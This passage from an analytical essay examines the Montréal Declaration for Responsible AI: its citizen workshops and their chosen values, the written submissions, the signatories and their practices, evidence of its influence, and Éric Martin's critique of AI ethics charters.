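Dilhac and Abrassart find this result interesting because most debate about self-driving cars concerns accidents. They contrast it with MIT's Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. They had designed the scenario to avoid that question, and in their planning table they listed its ethical issue as the fair sharing of public space, so it is not very surprising that a group of cyclists and walkers talked about justice.

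Still, the participants did more than repeat what the scenario gave them. The scenario ends in an accident with at least three people to blame, yet they left responsibility off their list of priorities. They also came up with the VIP settings themselves.

Some of the proposals fit the problems better than others. A committee with real power could stop a company from selling faster journeys to the rich, but neither a committee nor a library course would make a centralised system much harder to hack. This is a limit of asking eight people to design policy in an afternoon. They were good at noticing what could go wrong, but some of the remedies required engineering expertise.

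A second table, at the co-construction day in Montréal, brought together nearly ten researchers and other specialists with one citizen who had already attended a library workshop. They discussed a delivery company that might replace a third of its jobs with AI and robots. Their front page announced a joint committee of government ministries, a $2 billion insurance fund to help workers retrain, and $10 billion over five years for digital literacy. The library group thought of local committees and libraries rather than ministries and budgets, but two tables are too few to tell whether this difference was typical.

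### What the tables chose

In its interim report, the Université de Montréal counted the priorities chosen at 45 workshop tables. The numbers below show how many tables in each sector chose a problem related to each value.

| Value | Education (9 tables) | Justice and policing (8) | Work (5) | Health (12) | Smart city (11) | Total (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
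| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Justice | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

Responsibility came first, followed by autonomy and privacy. The order partly reflects how many tables discussed each sector. Privacy ranked high partly because health had twelve tables, nine of which chose it, while work had five, all of which chose justice. If each sector counted equally, responsibility would still be first, but justice would rise from joint fifth to second or third. Its exact place is uncertain because the printed figures for justice add up to 23, not 21.

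The counts also depend on how the analysts sorted the answers. They asked each table for two or three problems, but the totals average about three and a half values per table because one problem could fall under several values. The loss of spontaneous journeys, for example, fell under both well-being and autonomy.

At the tables on justice and policing, responsibility meant that humans should make judicial decisions and that someone should answer for mistakes. Participants complained that nobody can be held to account for a decision if what went into it can't be traced. More generally, they wanted responsibility to include rules that would prevent harm. One said that people care less about whom to sue afterwards than about making sure that things don't go wrong.

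According to the interim report, most participants thought that AI should remain a tool and that a human should make the final decision, whatever the application. They had in mind court rulings, hiring and medical diagnoses. One table wanted a human judge to hear every appeal against a computer's decision. In December, Dilhac and Abrassart limited the requirement for a human decision to cases "when fundamental interests are at stake". This is more sensible, since minor decisions such as spellchecker corrections don't all need human approval, but it is narrower than the view the organisers had attributed to participants in June. Neither version includes a count of the participants who agreed with it.

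According to the organisers' figures, 34 of the 45 tables proposed legal provisions, 29 proposed training and 26 proposed new or existing bodies to oversee AI. More than half of the tables therefore proposed each measure, and each had some support in every sector, although only one of the nine education tables wanted an oversight body. These figures do not support the organisers' claim that all the tables agreed on new legal provisions, training for everyone and independent bodies to oversee AI.

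Participants made some quite specific suggestions, including a ministry for data ethics, a telephone line for reporting discrimination by connected devices, and a moratorium. Participants at one table, which discussed a smart refrigerator, proposed nationalising AI and making programmers civil servants. At eight of the twelve health tables, participants wanted certification or another way of evaluating AI. The booklet's examples of possible measures may have made some of these categories more popular.

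### Online answers and written submissions

People who did not come to a workshop could fill in an online questionnaire of 35 questions, five for each value in the draft. *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* (Gibert, 2018) summarises the answers of 83 people, several of whom knew a lot about AI.

A very large majority rejected autonomous weapons that can kill people. All of them wanted to know who receives and uses their personal data. Many also wanted a human to have the final say over intelligent systems, as the workshop participants did.

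The minority gave some good reasons for disagreeing. One respondent wrote that humans are corruptible and that an AI could have a stricter moral code. Another pointed out that an AI is useful because it can instantly weigh more factors than a person can, so having a human approve each decision would waste this advantage. In that respondent's view, a human should always take responsibility for the decision but need not make it, a distinction that is often missing from the workshop results.

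Respondents were divided about leaving a vulnerable person in the care of a robot. Some feared that families would neglect their duties, while others thought a robot was better than nothing where there were too few carers.

The organisers also received about fifteen written submissions, from individuals and from bodies such as Québec's privacy regulator and its professional order of engineers. The submissions probably covered privacy at the greatest length. Three contributors, Quintal, Sample and Racine, objected that the draft privacy principle let people find out what happened to their data but was written on the assumption that someone would collect it. They wanted data to stay private by default. The final principle also covers collection, which partly meets their objection.

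Several submissions, including one from the Québec technology industry's own association, called for an independent body to supervise AI. The privacy regulator and a Montréal AI ethics group both argued that self-regulation would not be enough. Many workshop tables made similar proposals, and this agreement is useful evidence because the submissions were not based on discussions of the same scenarios.

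### Who took part

The organisers recruited many participants through university faculties, research centres and their networks, which reached people who develop or use AI. They tried to reach the general public through social media and their partners' websites, but the libraries' local efforts worked best.

Almost as many women as men took part, though the chart of sex covers only 227 of the 500 participants. The largest age group was 19 to 34, and a large majority had some education beyond secondary school. About a third of respondents named more than one sector of work, so the occupational figures count them more than once.

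These were people who had heard about an event on AI ethics and had an afternoon or a whole day to spare for it. The results therefore cannot show what share of Quebecers held any of these views. Older people, people with little schooling and people who work at weekends might have chosen other problems. (Several of the library sessions took place on a Saturday.)

Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran shorter cafés outside the libraries, including a small one at the Maison d'Haïti for secondary school students and retired people from the Saint-Michel district. Participants there discussed a scenario about a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as something people do for each other, and worried that a machine would take away the "touch of love". Dilhac and Abrassart note that this concern had not come up in the other consultations that used the scenario.

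The workshops are better evidence of the range of people's concerns than of how common each concern is. Knowing the range is often enough for drafting principles. If participants at one table notice that self-driving cars could favour rich passengers, the drafters can address the problem whether 5% or 50% of the public would have thought of it. Counts matter more when the drafters claim public support for a particular measure.

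It is also hard to tell how much the participants shaped the final text. Experts wrote the first draft, the scenarios and the booklet, and experts interpreted the results and wrote the final principles. The participants did influence what the drafters considered, and some of the new principles follow the discussions closely, but the drafters made the final choice. Dilhac and Abrassart say that the working committees stayed faithful to what the workshops proposed, but their outline of the process includes no stage between the workshops' recommendations and the finished Declaration at which participants could approve or reject the wording.

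### Later workshops

The team used the same three rounds in Paris in October 2018, with 26 people at three tables. One scenario concerned a fake video of a president that spreads shortly before an election. The seven researchers, experts and students at that table proposed open-source tools for detecting fakes and an independent body to label news red, yellow or green by reliability. They opposed automatic removal of false stories because they thought it would harm freedom of expression. Déclaration de Montréal reports that they preferred professional standards to legal controls on false information, whereas legal provisions had been the most common proposal in Québec.

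That autumn, the team also held a discussion with members of a coalition for cultural diversity and had graduate students turn citizens' concerns into short policy briefs. Dilhac and Abrassart planned to publish an open-source kit so that others could run similar workshops.

After the 2020 deliberation for UNESCO, Dilhac had another chance to consult people about AI through his work on Canada's public awareness group. The federal consultation combined a survey with online workshops called "Open Dialogue: Artificial Intelligence in Canada". Its organisers gave survey respondents a plain-language definition of AI and wrote a deliberation guide for the workshops that explained it more fully, much as the Montréal team's booklet had.

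## What signatories and critics made of the Declaration

The Declaration is voluntary, so its effect depends on which people and organisations adopt it. By November 2021, 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed, according to a slide from the Montréal Declaration team. The team's list, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, had 277 names in September 2024. Its French version, *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*, had reached 306 by January 2026, and the Montréal Declaration site still gave that number in May.

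About 68 organisations a year signed the Declaration in the first three years, and about 26 a year from then until January 2026. ChatGPT was released during the slower period, and many more companies then began to use AI, but few of them seem to have signed as a result.

### Who signed, and what signing involves

The Montréal Declaration's featured signatories include the City of Montréal, McGill University, the Université de Montréal's hospital and Québec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers. Québec's privacy regulator and the National Research Council of Canada have also signed. The full list includes small consultancies, a Tanzanian research society, an Indonesian free-expression network and the Munich "embassy" of Užupis, an artists' district of Vilnius that declared itself a republic.

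Signing the Declaration is easy. The Montréal Declaration's page *I sign the Declaration* has one link for citizens and another for organisations, and mentions no obligations. Nobody seems to check the entries closely. In 2024 the list had both "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI", on consecutive lines, and classed the Québec Liberal Party as a government institution. The number of signatures is a fair measure of goodwill towards the text, but weak evidence of how signatories behave.

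### What signatories said in 2023

In *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (2023), Alexandre Bretel tried to find out what the Declaration had changed in practice, especially in Québec. Bretel, then a doctoral student in AI ethics at Grenoble, spent three months at Mila. He contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations and interviewed about ten, including investment funds, software companies, artists, human rights institutes and centres that help people in difficulty.

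He asked them why they had signed, how they applied the principle of responsibility, and what they thought of the other principles. Some had signed after a bad experience, such as harassment, plagiarism or identity theft, made ethics feel more urgent to them.

Bretel summarises eleven answers about responsibility, one from each interview, most of them opinions. One respondent said that young people should learn the golden rule. Another said that private companies must not let governments use their tools against minorities, as China has done with the Uyghurs. A third wanted AI models that outsiders could audit.

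A few described how they worked:

- A software company, whose product could end up in self-driving cars or medical robots, accepted responsibility for its software's results but thought its own share was small.
- An organisation in the social economy made decisions by one vote per person, whatever capital each had put in, and its community elected the board.
- In another organisation, an ethicist supervised the project from design to market, and the engineers delegated responsibility to that person.

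Nobody in Bretel's summaries describes a practice that their organisation changed because it had signed the Declaration. Elected boards, for example, are normal in co-operatives and would exist without it. The arrangement with the ethicist is the most specific to AI. An ethicist can notice problems that engineers miss, but engineers who have handed responsibility to a colleague have less reason to look for problems themselves.

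Bretel concludes that the organisations were still trying to understand the ethical and legal issues they faced. Many had read the Declaration as a general ethics charter, which is why organisations with little connection to computing had signed it. They also often used "responsibility" as a synonym for "ethics". He sees no need to update the Declaration's concepts but thinks a more precise definition of responsibility would help. His interviews better support the second view.

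The study isn't independent. Bretel thanks Dilhac and two professors in France for supervising it, and the Université de Montréal helped pay for it. This would matter more if he had found large effects, since people involved in the study had reasons to hope for them. The low response rate probably also makes the results look too favourable, because organisations that had acted on the principles had more reason to agree to an interview.

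### Tools, a start-up and public policy

Antoine Congost of IVADO, a Montréal organisation that promotes AI research and its use, gave a broader account at an industry meeting on 4 June 2024. He had worked on projects to publicise and apply the Declaration. His talk appears in *Action IA* (2024), a collective report edited by Lesly Nzeusseu Kouamou, Nicolas Martin and Pierrich Plusquellec.

Congost lists several tools that make the principles more practical. The AMF and Algora Lab published detailed recommendations for finance on governance, risk assessment and customer protection. CHUM built an online guide for health entrepreneurs. Obvia, a Québec observatory on the social effects of AI, published a grid of questions to help professionals think through the ethics of a system. Mila and Obvia also drew on the Declaration for their internal charters.

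Most of these organisations were already close to the project. Dilhac directs Algora Lab, Bengio led Mila, and Obvia's director, Lyse Langlois, belonged to the Declaration's scientific team, according to *Sciences et dissonances*, a report on Canadian AI research by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues. Tools built from the text by organisations with no such ties would be stronger evidence of influence. The sums can also be small. A project to apply the Declaration to access for people with disabilities received $13,276, according to the Montréal Declaration site.

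Congost writes that few signatories report any change inside their organisations. Some find the principles too theoretical, and ethics can look like a handicap in an industry that profits from collecting personal data. Signatories want training and help interpreting the principles. Congost gives no figures. He links to Bretel's study and repeats its finding about the general ethics charter, so the two accounts probably rest partly on the same interviews.

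The same report gives one example of a product that the principles may have shaped. EmoScienS, a company that Plusquellec co-founded in 2019, makes software that tracks users' facial expressions while they work or play at a computer and shows them which emotions they displayed. Such software could easily become a tool for employers to monitor staff. Plusquellec says his team relied on the Declaration early in the design. The software keeps no images, users decide when to turn it on, and only they can see their results.

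These are real design choices that fit the privacy and autonomy principles well, but the Declaration was not the only influence on them. Law professor Vincent Gautrais and a colleague spent two years with the company on a data protection assessment, and Gautrais was one of the nine people who wrote the Declaration's first draft. The company therefore had much more help than a signatory gets from reading the text, which supports Congost's view that organisations need guidance.

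There is less evidence that the Declaration influenced public policy. Congost says that members of the scientific team helped the OECD and UNESCO develop standards, which shows that they had access to the people writing them. He also says that new regulations include most of the Declaration's concepts, but this is weak evidence of influence because privacy, fairness and transparency were common themes before the Declaration came out. Dilhac and Abrassart noted in 2018 that guidelines in different countries were converging. The AMF report is the closest link to a regulator, but it contains recommendations rather than rules. None of these accounts identifies a law that took its wording from the Declaration, and there appears to be no independent study from 2025 or 2026 that measures its influence.

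### Éric Martin's critique

Congost thinks the principles need more support to work. Martin, who teaches at a Québec college, names both the Declaration and Dilhac in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* (2021). Martin thinks this kind of ethics cannot work and that its main effect is to make the public accept AI.

Martin starts from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who sorts theories of technology by two questions: whether technology is neutral or carries values, and whether people control it or it develops by a logic of its own. Martin says liberal AI ethicists see technology as a neutral tool under human control. His own view is closer to the critical theory of the Frankfurt School. He thinks technology carries the values of the society that produces it, and that people could control it only after changing that society. As long as the pursuit of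 profit drives AI, he argues, ethicists who don't question capitalism can deal only with side effects.

This is why Martin says AI ethics comes after the fact. Ethicists ask how to program a self-driving car but never whether anyone should build one. They ask whether an algorithm is biased but not whether a machine should be making the judgement. He calls this, in a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, "abandon du décisif au profit du trivial" (giving up the decisive for the trivial).

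Martin then argues that companies were already breaching the Declaration's principles when it came out. The Declaration promised a just and equitable society, but in January 2018 the oil company Suncor had announced that it would cut about 500 truck-driving jobs in Canada over six years as it brought in driverless trucks. Martin also objects to Dilhac's position, seeing him as a participant in the spread of AI rather than an independent critic, because Dilhac worked closely with Bengio, joined Mila and sat with business people on the federal government's AI advisory council.

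Dilhac and Abrassart asked whether Melody, their medical chatbot, should exist at all, and workshop participants proposed a moratorium and even nationalisation, though neither became a principle. Martin is therefore wrong that these ethicists never ask whether to build something. The charge that they treat technology as neutral is also too simple, because the committee's preamble on the Université de Montréal site warns against the illusion that we can master the future through calculation, and calls ruling society by algorithm "an old pipe dream".

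He is more persuasive about capitalism. The principles mention monopolies, working conditions and inequality, but they are written on the assumption that private companies will develop much of the technology. The equity principle helps a Suncor driver only if a government or an employer acts on it. A breach doesn't prove that a principle is useless, since people break laws too, but someone whose employer breaks the law can go to court.

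There is good evidence that the Declaration has helped to sell AI. Martin reports that Montréal International, which recruits foreign investors, used it as a selling point. The founder of a Silicon Valley investment fund said that Montréal would attract more talent through its interest in ethics than by competing on salaries, where it could not win. Congost, who supports the Declaration, also says that it helps signatories attract staff, funding and partners. Martin compares this with fair-trade coffee, which comes with reassurance for the buyer. The comparison is generous to the Declaration, because independent bodies certify fair-trade coffee.

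A case from 2020 supports part of Martin's argument. Mila was developing COVI, an app for tracing COVID-19 infections, with help from ethicists including Jocelyn Maclure, Christine Tappolet and Martin Gibert, who had all worked on the Declaration. According to Martin, the federal government rejected the app because it would have collected location data and a great deal of health and demographic data. The advisers knew the principles well, but it was the government that made the decision that protected the public. The case also counts against Martin, because an ordinary elected government refused an AI system without any change to the economy.

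Martin also criticises Maclure for dismissing warnings about superintelligence in 2017 on the word of Bengio and Joëlle Pineau, who were developing AI themselves. This criticism is stronger now that Bengio gives such warnings himself.

### The organisers' reply

In the 2018 report, Dilhac and Abrassart list similar objections they had heard during the consultation. People asked whether the exercise was a little vain, whether setting principles for AI amounted to endorsing it, and why the team didn't put its energy into criticism. The two accept that past technologies have given people grounds for distrust, but reply that deploring AI's effects will neither stop innovation nor change its course. They want critics to support and join the public deliberation, which they see as a way to keep control of the technology.

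This reply is only partly convincing. It assumes innovation will continue whatever critics do, which is the assumption Martin objects to. Deliberation also has the weakness attributed to criticism, because a workshop cannot stop a product either. The government that rejected COVI had the power to refuse it, and both public criticism and deliberation can persuade a government to use that power.

The reply works better against Martin's own proposal. He wants democratic control of technology, guided by a new hierarchy of values, but he doesn't explain how citizens would agree on one. He dismisses consultations because he thinks they merely collect opinions that the system has already shaped. If he is right, it is hard to see how the democratic control he wants could begin. The Montréal workshops were at least a start, despite the doubts about who took part.

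Martin and Dilhac therefore agree that the public should decide, but they disagree about whether it can do so within the present economy. They also disagree about whether to rank values, since Martin thinks a list of unranked principles will be incoherent.

Despite the invitation to critics, Chartier-Edwards and colleagues write that the consultation's design in some sense excluded important critical voices in research on AI and big data. They cite a 2020 paper by Jonathan Roberge and others for this, but Roberge also co-wrote their report, so the two sources aren't independent.

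They add that the scientific committee consisted largely of computer scientists, other researchers and entrepreneurs who would benefit directly from the wide use of AI. This is an exaggeration for the first draft. Its nine authors included two from computer science departments, three from philosophy departments, and others from law and public health. But four of the nine had posts at Mila or IVADO, which both promote AI. That is a substantial conflict of interest in a group deciding which limits to propose.

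Chartier-Edwards and colleagues also call "responsible AI" a vague expression, now common in Canadian institutions and companies, that people can easily empty of meaning. Bretel's interviews support this, since even organisations that had signed the Declaration had trouble defining responsibility.

### Too many charters

Members of the public also asked Dilhac and Abrassart whether there were already too many manifestos on AI ethics. Besides the Asilomar principles, an international engineers' association had published long guidelines in 2017. Many more have appeared since. In *Action IA*, the philosopher Andréane Sabourin Laflamme says there are several hundred charters, declarations and codes worldwide, and that their effects remain limited.

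Because there are so many AI ethics charters, an organisation can pick the one with the weakest requirements. Suppose a lender doesn't want the authorities to inspect the code it uses to approve loans. The Montréal Declaration says they must always be able to, so the lender could instead sign a charter that only praises transparency and still advertise its commitment to responsible AI. It could also sign the Declaration and ignore that clause, since no one would check.

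If the convergence that Dilhac and Abrassart observed extended to the details, it would be a good answer, because there would be no mild charter to pick. But agreeing that privacy matters is much easier than agreeing on who may inspect a company's code. The scale of their public consultation is some reason for a legislature to prefer their list when writing a law, but no reason for the lender to choose a stricter text.

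Congost gives a more practical answer and calls for better incentives, such as clear regulation or certification. The Declaration's policy recommendations include an audit and certification scheme. Canada's proposed AI law died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. The European Union's AI Act is in force and carries fines, and a company that sells AI in Europe cannot choose to follow a milder charter instead.
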